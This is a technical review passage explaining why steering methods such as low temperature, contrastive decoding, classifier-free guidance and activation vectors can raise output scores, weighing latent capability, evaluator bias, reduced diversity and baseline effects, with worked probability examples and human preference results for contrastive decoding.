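# Why steered model outputs can score better than unsteered ones, and what that reveals

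## Steering, scoring and the rival explanations

Steering shifts a trained generative model's outputs by changing how the model runs, while leaving its weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. Some methods change decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into words. Others change activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to those probabilities. People steer models mostly to control them, for instance to make a chatbot follow its instructions or an image match its caption. Steered outputs often also score higher than unsteered ones, and the reason is not obvious, since steering doesn't train the model any further.

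*From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) describes adding a fixed vector, meant to bring out analogies, to the activations of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open Google model with about nine billion weights, while it answered 300 requests for an explanation. The analogy score rose from 2.74 to 3.53 on a five-point scale, but fluency also rose, from 3.96 to 4.31, as did the score for keeping to the question. *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, by the blogger dnhkng, describes a cruder change, which made the open model Qwen2-72B run a block of seven middle layers twice. The modified model took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models, with no change to its weights.

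### From probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one token, appends it, has the model compute probabilities for the longer text, and repeats.

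The model computes a probability for each token, and the program then picks a token in a separate step. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) represents the probabilities as a line of length 1, divided into one piece per token, with each piece as long as the token's probability. Sampling is like throwing a dart at random at the line and taking the token it hits, so "all" comes up 44 per cent of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the longest piece, which here is "all".

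Before sampling, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the four probabilities above become 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they flatten to 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. As T falls towards zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Other rules remove low-probability tokens altogether. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, commonly between 0.9 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.9 removes "that". A plausibility constraint excludes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With the fraction at 0.2, the cutoff is 0.088, which also removes "that". With the fraction at 1, only "all" is left, so the constraint is equivalent to greedy decoding.

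### What steering changes

Decoding changes adjust the model's output probabilities without changing the computation that produces them. The simplest is lowering the temperature. Contrastive decoding compares the probabilities from two models. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, ran a large model beside a small one and chose tokens that were most probable under the large model relative to the small one. In their example, greedy decoding from the large model repeats "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", while contrastive decoding picks the correct "1961", a token with a probability of only 0.1. Li and colleagues also added a plausibility constraint, because the comparison alone would sometimes pick nonsense. The token "NetMessage", for example, has a probability of about three in a billion under the large model, but so much less under the small one that it would be chosen. Classifier-free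 guidance (CFG) needs only one model. It compares the model's predictions with and without the prompt, then amplifies the difference. The guidance scale sets the amount of amplification, and 1 means none. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted the method from images to text. In one of their examples, a chatbot told to answer enthusiastically gave a flat answer with ordinary sampling and an excited one at a guidance scale of 5.

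A language model is a stack of layers, and at each layer every token of the text has its own list of numbers, typically thousands of them, called activations. The last layer's activations determine the next-token probabilities. Activation steering adds another list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations at a chosen layer while the model generates text. Researchers usually compute this vector by subtraction. Xu ran the model on prompts of the form "Explain [concept] using an analogy" and "Explain [concept] technically", averaged each group's activations at the last token of the prompt, and took the difference. A coefficient sets how strongly the vector is applied. On the Gemma models, scores peaked at a coefficient of 1 and collapsed at 1.5 and above. Because the added vector passes through all the later layers before it affects any probability, its effect on the text is much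 harder to predict than the effect of lowering the temperature.

Jurafsky and Martin point out that a different prompt also changes the activations but not the weights. Prompting is not steering as defined here, because it changes the model's input rather than how the model runs on a given input.

Much of the evidence comes from image generators, most of which are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left, predicting at each step what to take away. CFG alters each of these predictions. Diffusion models don't choose a next token, so greedy decoding has no direct counterpart. An unsteered image is one made at a guidance scale of 1.

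### How outputs get their scores

The most reliable scores come from tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. A script compares the model's final number with the known solution to a math problem, or runs the model's program against a set of tests. Researchers often report pass@k for these tasks, which is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in one sample out of ten, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.1, its pass@10 is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.65, and its pass@100 is very nearly 1. A large k therefore separates a model that rarely finds the answer from one that never does, but only on tasks where guessing rarely succeeds. On multiple-choice questions with four options, blind guessing has a pass@10 of 0.94.

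Most writing can't be scored against an answer key, so someone has to read it. Li and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two continuations of the same opening was more fluent or more coherent, with ties allowed. Human reading is slow, so many experimenters instead use a judge model, a language model that grades text against written criteria. Xu's judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, scored each answer from one to five on analogy, fluency and keeping to the question. Fifteen human raters then scored a sample of the answers for analogy, and their ranking correlated with the judge's at 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They did not score fluency, so only the judge's scores support the puzzling part of the result.

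*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports a similar check on 320 pairs of steered and unsteered outputs. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the majority of three human reviewers was 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is decent agreement, but only on which of two outputs showed a named trait. It doesn't show whether the judge and humans would agree on which output is better.

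A preference model predicts which output people will prefer, without using written criteria. Its developers train it on human choices between outputs. Its predictions can only be as good as those choices, and steering can easily produce outputs unlike any in its training data.

Some measures apply to a whole collection of outputs. MAUVE, which Li and colleagues used, compares a set of generated texts with a set of human-written ones. They also used a measure called diversity, which measures how rarely word sequences recur within a text. This is different from variety across many answers to one prompt. A model can repeat little within each text yet give similar answers every time, or the reverse.

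### What "unsteered" leaves open

Generating text from a language model requires a decoding rule, and the choice of rule can matter more than the steering under study. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) tested the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, a benchmark of competition problems. It solved 35.9 per cent of them when sampled at temperature 1 and 62.3 per cent at temperature 0.25. A low temperature also raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, from 33.0 to 64.3, but made almost no difference on a set of graduate-level science questions (29.4 against 29.5). The more elaborate sampling method that Zhou and colleagues propose reached 71.9 per cent on MATH500, a gain of 36 points over temperature 1 but of fewer than ten over the low temperature.

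Sampling can score worse than greedy decoding partly because small risks add up over many tokens. Aboulalaâ puts the combined probability of all the implausible tokens at a few per cent, say three, at each step. A 500-token answer is then almost certain to include at least one of them, and everything after it builds on the mistake. The same gap between sampling and greedy decoding appears in models that take images as well as text. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a judge model scored Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to questions about images at 73.9 when they were sampled at temperature 1 and 83.6 when they were decoded greedily.

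Greedy decoding doesn't always help, however. Li and colleagues note that it tends to become repetitive in long open-ended text, while sampling tends to drift off topic. *3DCodeBench* (2026), which tests how well models write code for three-dimensional objects, found no distinguishable difference between temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1 for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, but scores for the smaller Flash Lite peaked sharply at 0.7. Stronger models may be less sensitive to temperature, but one benchmark and one model family are weak evidence for that.

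For many current models, nobody outside the company can check this. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, a 2026 paper, set out to use greedy decoding on all 205 models in a catalogue but found that 33 offer no control over temperature, including OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onwards. Activation steering also requires access to a model's internals, so experiments with it mostly use open models, many of them small.

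What "unsteered" means therefore depends on the comparison. A low temperature counts as steering when the comparison is with temperature 1, but it is part of the unsteered condition when the experimenter adds another method to it.

### Four explanations

A model's latent capability is its ability to produce better outputs than it usually does under its default settings. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, which Zhou and colleagues build on, Karan and Du (2025) argue that base models (models without the later rounds of training for instructions and reasoning) are much more capable in a single try than they appear under the usual sampling. Their evidence comes from sharpening, which shifts probability towards outputs to which the model already assigns high probability. Without any further training, sharpening brought base models close to the performance of versions trained with reinforcement learning,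 and past it on some tasks.

Evaluator bias is the tendency of a rater or metric to reward something other than the quality it is meant to measure. A judge that gives vivid prose extra points for fluency would produce Xu's result even if fluency had not improved. Tuning the steering can make this problem worse. Xu tried the vector at every layer on 100 development prompts and kept the layer with the best combined score from the judge. The 300 test prompts were separate, so the gain is not a fluke of the selection. But this kind of search picks the setting that the judge scores highest, even if the high score comes from bias.

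A model can also raise its average score by producing less varied outputs, which is the reduced-diversity explanation. Sanchez and colleagues note that in earlier work on images, guidance above 1 improved an automatic quality score but reduced variety, and they found that CFG concentrates the probabilities in text as well. Each picture or answer looks fine alone, so the loss shows only when many are viewed together. Karan and Du describe a parallel from training, where models after reinforcement learning beat their base models on one try but fall behind them when both get many tries.

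A baseline effect is a gain that exists only because the experimenter ran or scored the unsteered model unfavourably. The standard example is contrastive decoding on models that read images. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) applied the plausibility constraint that normally accompanies the contrast to a sampled model, without the contrast itself. Accuracy on POPE, a test that asks whether a given object is in a picture, rose by about 2.5 per cent, on a par with the full contrastive methods, because the constraint had made sampling close to greedy decoding. Scoring can also mislead. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) point out that models lean towards some behaviours without steering, so an evaluation should focus on cases where the unsteered model does not already show the behaviour. When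 they did this with Llama 2 7B Chat, some activation steering was weaker than earlier reports had suggested.

The table shows what should happen to a gain under five checks if each explanation is correct. Four checks change the scoring or the comparison, and the fifth replaces the intervention with random noise of the same size. Results from the fifth check have differed between studies. Random vectors did not improve Xu's scores, but noise did at least as well as the contrast in Bendre and colleagues' experiments.

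| Explanation | Checked answers | A second evaluator | Greedy baseline | Noise in place of the intervention | Large k or equal diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent capability | Gain survives | Gain survives | Survives, unless greedy decoding already brings the ability out | Gain vanishes | Shrinks at large k as the unsteered model catches up; survives at equal diversity |
| Evaluator bias | Gain vanishes | Vanishes, unless both evaluators share the bias | Gain survives | Vanishes, unless noise also produces the rewarded property | No gain in pass@k at any k; the biased score stays higher at equal diversity |
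| Reduced diversity | Survives for single answers, if likely answers tend to be right | Gain survives | Mostly vanishes | Survives only if the noise, or a constraint left in place, also narrows the outputs | Reverses at large k; vanishes at equal diversity |
| Baseline effect | Gain survives | Gain survives | Vanishes, if the handicap was sampling | Survives, if the rest of the set-up stays the same | No fixed prediction |

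No single column is enough to identify the explanation. A gain on answers checked for correctness rules out a judge's taste but little else, since a badly run baseline also produces wrong answers. A gain that disappears when compared with greedy decoding could come from a badly run baseline or a loss of variety, and measuring variety requires many samples per prompt.

Several explanations can hold at once, and sometimes they describe the same fact. Lowering the temperature alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score by 26 points. That gain reflects latent capability, because the weights stayed the same and the model got more answers right. It would also be a baseline effect in a paper that credited a new sampling method with its whole lead over temperature 1. And if the model did better at temperature 1 than at the lower temperature when given a hundred tries per problem, the lower temperature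 would have reduced the diversity of its answers.

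## Theory: why a model's own probabilities need not give the best outputs

A language model's probabilities describe which text is likely to come next, and likely text is not always good. Changing how a program picks outputs can therefore raise their quality, or at least their scores, without further training.

### How training leaves probability on bad text

Maximum-likelihood training, the standard method, adjusts a model's weights to give high probability to text that people have written. The loss on each token is −log p (all logarithms here are natural), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average loss barely changes when a model puts a little probability on junk, but it rises sharply when the model gives almost no probability to something people do write. Suppose the training data contains only two continuations, which are equally common. A model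 that gives each of them 0.49 and spreads the remaining 0.02 over junk has an average loss of 0.71, close to the minimum possible of 0.69. A model that gives one of them 0.999 and the other 0.001 never produces junk, but its average loss is 3.45.

Training therefore penalizes a model heavily for giving good text too little probability, but only lightly for giving bad text too much. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, describe this as putting recall before precision. But anyone who reads samples from the model is judging its precision, which is how much of the text it is likely to produce is good.

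Aboulalaâ estimates that a few per cent of the probability at each step is on bad tokens. Even if it were only 1 per cent, a 100-token text would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of containing at least one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, attribute the incoherence of text sampled at temperature 1 to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together get too much probability. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes. The sampled text drifted to cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and an unexplained remark about lunch.

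Text sampled this way was also less probable under the model than text written by people. Holtzman and colleagues think that one odd token creates an odd context, which makes further odd tokens more likely. The 63 per cent figure does not account for this effect and counts harmless and ruinous slips equally, so it can only illustrate the mechanism, not estimate the damage.

People make mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and a model that fit its human-written training data perfectly would make the same mistakes just as often. Readers who want better-than-average writing might therefore prefer steered output even from such a model.

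### The likelihood trap

Searching for the most probable text fails badly for open-ended writing, even if improbable tokens are what harm the output. Greedy decoding is a crude search, because the most probable text need not begin with the most probable first token. Beam search is more thorough, because it extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step. When Holtzman and colleagues ran a beam search with 32 partial texts on the unicorn story, GPT-2 Large repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With 64 or more, the search tended to stop immediately after the prompt.

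Both failures occur because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every further token lowers it. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 0.00003, so stopping immediately is more probable even if its probability is only one in ten thousand. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, so after a few repetitions, a loop's further tokens barely lower the text's probability.

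The most probable text would be unusual even without loops. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most probable run of 100 flips is all heads, but in practice nobody will ever see it. Typical runs have about 60 heads and 40 tails. Human writing similarly mixes predictable words with surprising ones, and searching for the most probable text removes the surprising ones.

Zhang and colleagues measured where higher probability stops improving text. They had 146 crowd workers rate 100 GPT-2 continuations, which covered a wide range of probabilities, on a five-point scale. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. The continuations were 30 tokens long, so −58 corresponds to an average probability of roughly 0.14 per token. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, a reasonable continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one at −14 mostly copied the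 prompt. More probable text is generally better, but the most probable text is surprisingly bad, a pattern they named the likelihood trap.

Fewer than 0.5 per cent of ordinary samples were more probable than the turning point, so sampling at temperature 1 almost never reaches the range where quality falls as probability rises. This leaves a lot of room to raise quality by favouring more probable text before reaching that range.

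Researchers disagree about whether the problem is the search or the probabilities. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that maximising probability is the wrong aim for open-ended text. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues blame the training objective, which they say leaves too much probability on repeats and frequent words. After they added a training penalty for these, ordinary beam search produced less repetitive text, and human evaluators rated it above text from nucleus sampling. If Welleck and colleagues are right, some decoding methods improve text by compensating for a flaw in training, and the advantage of those methods should shrink as training improves.

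### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole texts

Lowering the temperature is the simplest form of sharpening, and it works on one token at a time. Write α for 1/T, the power to which it raises each next-token probability, so that a temperature of 0.5 means α = 2. The power distribution applies the same operation to whole texts:

P(x) = p(x)<sup>α</sup> / Σ<sub>y</sub> p(y)<sup>α</sup>

Here p(x) is the model's probability for the complete text x, and the sum runs over every possible text y. With α = 2, a text that was three times as probable as another becomes nine times as probable.

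Low-temperature sampling rescales the probabilities after every token, while the power distribution rescales them only once. The two methods would otherwise be identical, because p(x) is a product of token probabilities and the power of a product is the product of the powers. Zhang and colleagues give an example with four possible texts, two beginning with token A and two with token B. The table shows the full calculation.

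| Text | Model | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first ending | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| A, second ending | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| B, first ending | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| B, second ending | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

A and B both start with a probability of 0.5, so they stay equal at the first step whatever the temperature. The power distribution gives A 0.58 and B 0.42, because A leads to the most probable text. Karan and Du prove that the two methods differ in general. Low temperature adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow a token and then raises the sum to the power α. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete text to the power α first and then adds up the results. In the example, (0.10 + 0.40)² equals (0.25 + 0.25)², but 0.10² + 0.40² is 0.17 and 0.25² + 0.25² is 0.125. Zhou and colleagues show that the two distributions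 can be almost entirely different even for texts of two tokens.

Karan and Du argue that the power distribution suits reasoning, where an early token can look good on average and still lead only to mediocre solutions. But because the power distribution favours outputs that are individually likely, it can also make answers worse. Suppose a wrong answer has one wording with a probability of 0.4, while the right answer has three wordings with a probability of 0.2 each, and the first token decides between right and wrong. The model then gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. A temperature of 0.5 raises this to 69 per cent, but the power distribution with α = 2 lowers it to 43 per cent. Experiments are needed to show which case is more common in real problems.

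Exact sampling from the power distribution is infeasible because the sum in the formula has too many terms, about 10<sup>470</sup> for texts of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. Karan and Du avoid computing the sum by repeatedly revising a draft. Their program cuts the draft at a random point, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new version according to a ratio in which the sum cancels out. As the number of revisions grows, the distribution of the resulting texts approaches the power distribution.

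Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that with realistic amounts of compute, power samplers stop well short of the power distribution they target. When the researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to match that distribution directly, its answers collapsed into overly short ones. This is the likelihood trap again, in a much newer model than GPT-2. The samplers avoid this collapse because they don't reach their target.

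### What the sharpening account assumes

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offer the fullest theory of why sharpening might help. They try to explain how a model can improve using only its own outputs, given that processing those outputs cannot create information the model lacks. They argue that the model already has the information, but extracting it takes a lot of computation. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, token by token, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every model.

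Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards answers with a high self-reward, a number computed from the model alone with no outside feedback. This is broader than lowering the temperature. The self-reward could be a grade that the model gives its own answer, but most of their theory uses the simplest choice, the log-probability of the whole answer. They acknowledge that this choice carries a "tacit assumption" that the most probable answer is a useful piece of hidden knowledge. The mathematics shows how many samples a method needs to find probable answers, but not whether those answers are correct, which has to be tested by experiment.

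Some evidence suggests that answers to which a model assigns higher probability tend to be better. On a set of math problems, correct solutions from the small model Phi-3.5-mini had noticeably higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Huang and colleagues also generated 50 answers per question and kept the most probable, a method called best-of-N. This often beat greedy decoding across seven models and six tasks.

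The likelihood trap and the other result can both hold, because the assumption only has to be true among the answers that a method can reach. A best-of-50 search rarely gets near the extreme end of the likelihood range, where Zhang and colleagues found the bad text. The tasks also differ, since a math problem has a right answer that many lines of working lead to, while a story has no single right answer.

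Zhang and colleagues' own experiment with whole-text sharpening fits the account less well. They discarded every text beyond the turning point and sharpened the rest, which should have removed the trap, yet raters still ranked the results below those of every token-by-token method. They then compared samples at temperature 0.7 with ordinary samples of the same total log-probability, and raters clearly preferred the low-temperature ones. So in open-ended text, low temperature must help in some way other than raising the probability of the whole text. It may keep each token plausible, whereas a text with the same total can combine many very safe tokens with one absurd one.

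The theory also requires coverage, meaning that the model must already give good answers a reasonable share of its probability. Sampling many answers and picking the best can find a correct solution that comes up once in a thousand samples, but won't help if it comes up once in a trillion. Latent capability in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on how much computing the method can use.

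### Contrasting two predictions

Contrastive decoding and CFG rest on a different assumption, that the difference between two predictions points towards better text. Both fit one formula:

score(x) = (1 + a) log p(x) − a log q(x)

Here p is the prediction to improve, q is the prediction to move away from, and a sets the strength. With a = 0, p is unchanged. Undoing the logarithm gives p(x) × (p(x)/q(x))<sup>a</sup>, which the program rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. A token gains probability if its ratio p(x)/q(x) is high compared with those of the other tokens.

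In CFG, p is the model's prediction with the prompt and q is its prediction without it. Sanchez and colleagues write the formula as log q + γ(log p − log q), where γ is the guidance scale. Setting γ = 1 + a gives the form above. By Bayes' rule, the ratio p/q is proportional to the probability of the prompt given the text, so CFG favours text from which a reader could guess the prompt. In contrastive decoding, p comes from a large model and q from a small one. Li and colleagues use the difference log p − log q, which is the limit of the shared formula as a grows.

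Low-temperature sampling is also a special case. If q gives every token the same probability, it cancels in the rescaling and leaves p<sup>1+a</sup>, which is sampling at a temperature of 1/(1 + a). Contrast with a = 1 therefore differs from sampling at a temperature of 0.5 only in q, and an example with four tokens shows how much that matters.

| Token | Strong model p | Weak model q | Ratio p/q | Temperature 0.5 | Contrast, a = 1 |
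|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.299 | 0.29999 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| E | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

For B, the calculation is 0.30 × 0.30/0.10 = 0.90. The four products add up to about 1.56, and 0.90 divided by that sum is 0.58.

Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so A stays on top however much the distribution is sharpened. The contrast moves B from second place to first, because the strong model gives it three times the probability that the weak model does. B and C are almost tied under the strong model, and only the weak model's probabilities separate them.

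E is a junk token with a probability of 0.1 per cent under the strong model and a hundredth of that under the weak model. Its probability rises to 6 per cent with a = 1, overtakes B's at about a = 1.6, and reaches 76 per cent with a = 2. Ranking tokens by log p − log q alone puts E first by a wide margin. Models also estimate small probabilities least accurately, so a ratio of two of them can be large by accident.

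The plausibility constraint prevents this by excluding tokens below a probability cutoff. Li and colleagues set the cutoff at one tenth of the top token's probability. In the example the cutoff is 0.04, which excludes E, so B ranks first. The constraint also prevents the opposite problem, where a good token ranks too low. After "unic", the piece that completes "unicorn" has a probability of about 0.99 under both models. Its ratio is close to 1, so the plain difference would rank it below any bad token with a higher ratio. The constraint leaves it as the only candidate. Even without the constraint, the shared formula with a moderate value of a handles this case better than the plain difference, because it still gives weight to p itself.

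The arithmetic does not make B a better token than A. Li and colleagues argue that small models repeat themselves and become incoherent more often than large ones, so penalising the tokens a small model favours should reduce those faults. Whether it does depends on the pair of models. If the small model favours a token because it is correct, the contrast lowers that token's probability, as it would here if A were the right answer.

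Sanchez and colleagues present CFG on text as an approximation to reweighting whole texts, but the program rescales the probabilities at each token. The resulting distribution over whole texts generally differs from the reweighted one, for the same reason that low-temperature sampling differs from the power distribution.

### Steering vectors as frozen differences

A steering vector is also a difference between two conditions, but one taken inside the network, between average activations with and without a trait. At the last layer, the link with the contrast formula is close. Sanchez and colleagues note that a model's logits, its raw token scores before conversion to probabilities, depend linearly on the activations of the last layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of those activations. Adding a vector there shifts every token's logit by a fixed amount, which equals the difference between its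 average logits in the two conditions times the coefficient. In terms of probability, each token gets multiplied by a fixed factor before rescaling. A shift of 1.1, for example, triples a token's weight, so B in the table would go from 0.30 to 0.56 if no other logit moved. (Many models normalise the activations just before this last calculation, so the shift is only roughly constant.)

CFG also adds a difference of logits, but it computes a new one at each position, whereas last-layer steering applies the same average, taken from earlier examples, at every position. If a vector for analogies triples the weight of the word "like", it does so both after "the heart is", where an analogy could begin, and after "I would", where it couldn't. A constant bias towards certain words can easily raise the score for a trait, but it is harder to see how it could improve reasoning, which depends on choosing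 different words at different points.

This simple picture doesn't hold for most experiments, because they add the vector at an earlier layer. The effect then depends on the text, so the vector could bring out a whole way of answering. It could also push the activations into a range that never occurred in training, which may be why Xu's scores collapsed at high coefficients. There is no general formula for the resulting distribution, so there is no theoretical reason to expect quality to rise or fall.

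### What guided image models sample from

The theory is most developed for CFG in diffusion models. At each noise level, a diffusion model estimates the direction in which a noisy picture's log-probability rises fastest. CFG takes 1 + a times the direction with the prompt and subtracts a times the direction without it, which is the contrast formula applied to directions. The common explanation was that this makes the final pictures follow the reweighted distribution p(x | prompt)<sup>γ</sup> × p(x)<sup>1−γ</sup>, rescaled to total 1.

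Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, proved that guided samples do not, in general, follow the reweighted distribution. The combined direction is correct for distributions that are first blurred with noise and then reweighted. To reach the reweighted distribution, the sampler would need the directions for distributions reweighted first and then blurred, which are different.

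Their first counterexample uses single numbers instead of pictures. The numbers follow a bell curve centred at zero, with a variance of 1 with the prompt and 2 without it. At a guidance scale of 3, the reweighted distribution has a variance of 0.5, while CFG gives 0.39 with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step and 0.25 with a deterministic one. At 7.5, a usual setting for the open image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the three variances are 0.24, 0.14 and 0.01. Deterministic guidance removes far more variety here than the common explanation predicts.

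In a second example, the data form two well-separated clusters, and the prompt selects one of them. Reweighting changes almost nothing here, but CFG still moves the outputs away from the cluster's true centre because it also acts at high noise levels, where the clusters overlap.

Bradley and Nakkiran also found that, in the limit of very small steps, CFG using the sampler with fresh noise is equivalent to alternating between an ordinary denoising step and a small random step towards a reweighted distribution with an exponent of 2γ − 1 instead of γ. Sharpening is therefore part of what CFG does, but one small step at each noise level is not enough to reach the sharpened distribution.

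Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived an exact formula for the deterministic sampler's output distribution. It is the reweighted distribution multiplied by a correction, exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) D(x)). D(x) is the squared gap between the directions with and without the prompt, weighted according to the noise schedule and summed along the path that leads to the picture x. Pictures become rarer if their paths cross regions where the two directions differ strongly. This fits the extra narrowing in the bell-curve example, and samples in a toy model matched the formula closely.

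A narrower distribution can have a better average without each picture being better. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) shows that guidance lowers the average of 1/c, where c is the probability that a classifier gives to the intended class. That average depends mostly on the worst pictures. If four pictures have c at 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the average of 1/c is about 26. If guidance changed them to 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the average would fall to 3.4, although three of the four would be slightly worse. Users would notice this kind of gain, which comes from avoiding failures, but the model's best pictures need not have improved.

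These results all assume exact directions, but a trained model has only estimates. In *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, Luo, Yao and Li (2026) study one type of estimation error that is harmless without guidance because it moves probability around without changing the overall distribution. Guidance changes the distribution, so the error no longer cancels out. For a class of simple mixtures, they prove that this effect eventually outweighs the other errors as the guidance scale grows. This is a plausible reason why strong guidance distorts pictures, though their evidence from real images is a visual comparison on small pictures.

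Another popular explanation is that guidance cancels errors, because a weaker prediction contains the same mistakes in larger form. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by measuring how accurately the guided model predicts the clean picture. Guidance makes the pictures look better, but in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium the published guidance scale increased the prediction error at every step, by up to four times. For most of the models tested, the most accurate scale was 1 or lower.

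Backour and colleagues propose that guidance restores missing variance. Many clean pictures could lie behind one noisy picture, and training teaches the model to predict their average. Averages vary less than the things averaged, so a sampler that takes a limited number of steps towards averages loses some natural variation. Guidance makes the predictions vary more. From this idea alone, they calculated guidance scales for eleven widely used models and came close to the values developers had picked by hand, for example 7.44 against 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They also predicted that guidance could work in either direction between two comparable models. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a model called CommonCanvas, pushing either one away from the other improved two standard quality metrics. Error cancelling can't easily explain this, because each model would have to be weaker than the other.

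The variance account concerns the spread of single-step predictions during sampling, while the narrowing in the bell-curve examples concerns the spread of finished pictures, so the two do not conflict. Backour and colleagues accept that CFG reduces the diversity of finished pictures.

### What the mathematics leaves open

Bradley and Nakkiran split the effect of guidance on perceived quality into the quality of an ideal sampler, with exact directions and infinitely small steps, and the real sampler's shortfall from that ideal. If quality rises with the guidance scale, either the ideal distribution looks better to people or the shortfall has shrunk, and they think both probably happen. A set of generated pictures could look better to people than a set of real ones, because their definition of perceived quality doesn't measure closeness to real pictures.

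The same split works for text, and each part has more than one explanation. An ideal distribution can score higher because it contains more correct answers that the model rarely gave before, because it leaves out unusual but good outputs, or because it has more of some property that the evaluator favors. A smaller shortfall might mean that steering keeps the model in regions where its estimates are good, or that the unsteered sampler was poor. Bradley and Nakkiran found that extra random correction steps sometimes produced high-quality images without guidance, which suggests that the unsteered sampler was part of the problem in at least some cases.

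The formulas don't show which of these explanations is right, because they contain probabilities but no measure of quality. In the four-token example, the probability of B rises from 0.30 to 0.58 whether B is the correct year in a biography or a showy adjective that a judge model scores highly.

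## Human comparisons of decoding methods

Probabilities can't show whether steered text is better, so researchers have asked people to compare it with unsteered text. Readers preferred text made with contrastive decoding and with CFG, at least on the qualities the researchers asked about. Researchers disagree about whether readers preferred text made with min-p sampling, a newer rule.

### Contrastive decoding

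Li and colleagues gave language models the first 32 words of passages from Wikipedia, news articles and stories, and had them continue each passage for 256 tokens. The large models were GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, and OPT-13B, with 13 billion. Each was paired with a weaker model, the smallest in its family. Of 60 crowd workers who took a screening test, about 20 passed. Those who passed read two continuations of the same opening, one of them generated by nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 at temperature 1. They chose which was more fluent (grammatical and natural) and which was more coherent (on topic).

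The table gives the percentage of answers that favoured each method. The rest were ties.

| Text | Large model | More coherent: contrastive | More coherent: nucleus | More fluent: contrastive | More fluent: nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 XL | 71 | 20 | 55 | 37 |
| Wikipedia | OPT-13B | 56 | 24 | 42 | 38 |
| News | GPT-2 XL | 71 | 25 | 58 | 30 |
| News | OPT-13B | 59 | 20 | 52 | 36 |
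| Stories | GPT-2 XL | 64 | 32 | 40 | 49 |
| Stories | OPT-13B | 62 | 28 | 45 | 26 |

In five of the six comparisons, contrastive decoding won on coherence significantly more often than it tied and lost combined. On fluency it did so only once, for GPT-2 XL on news, and readers found nucleus sampling more fluent for GPT-2 XL's stories.

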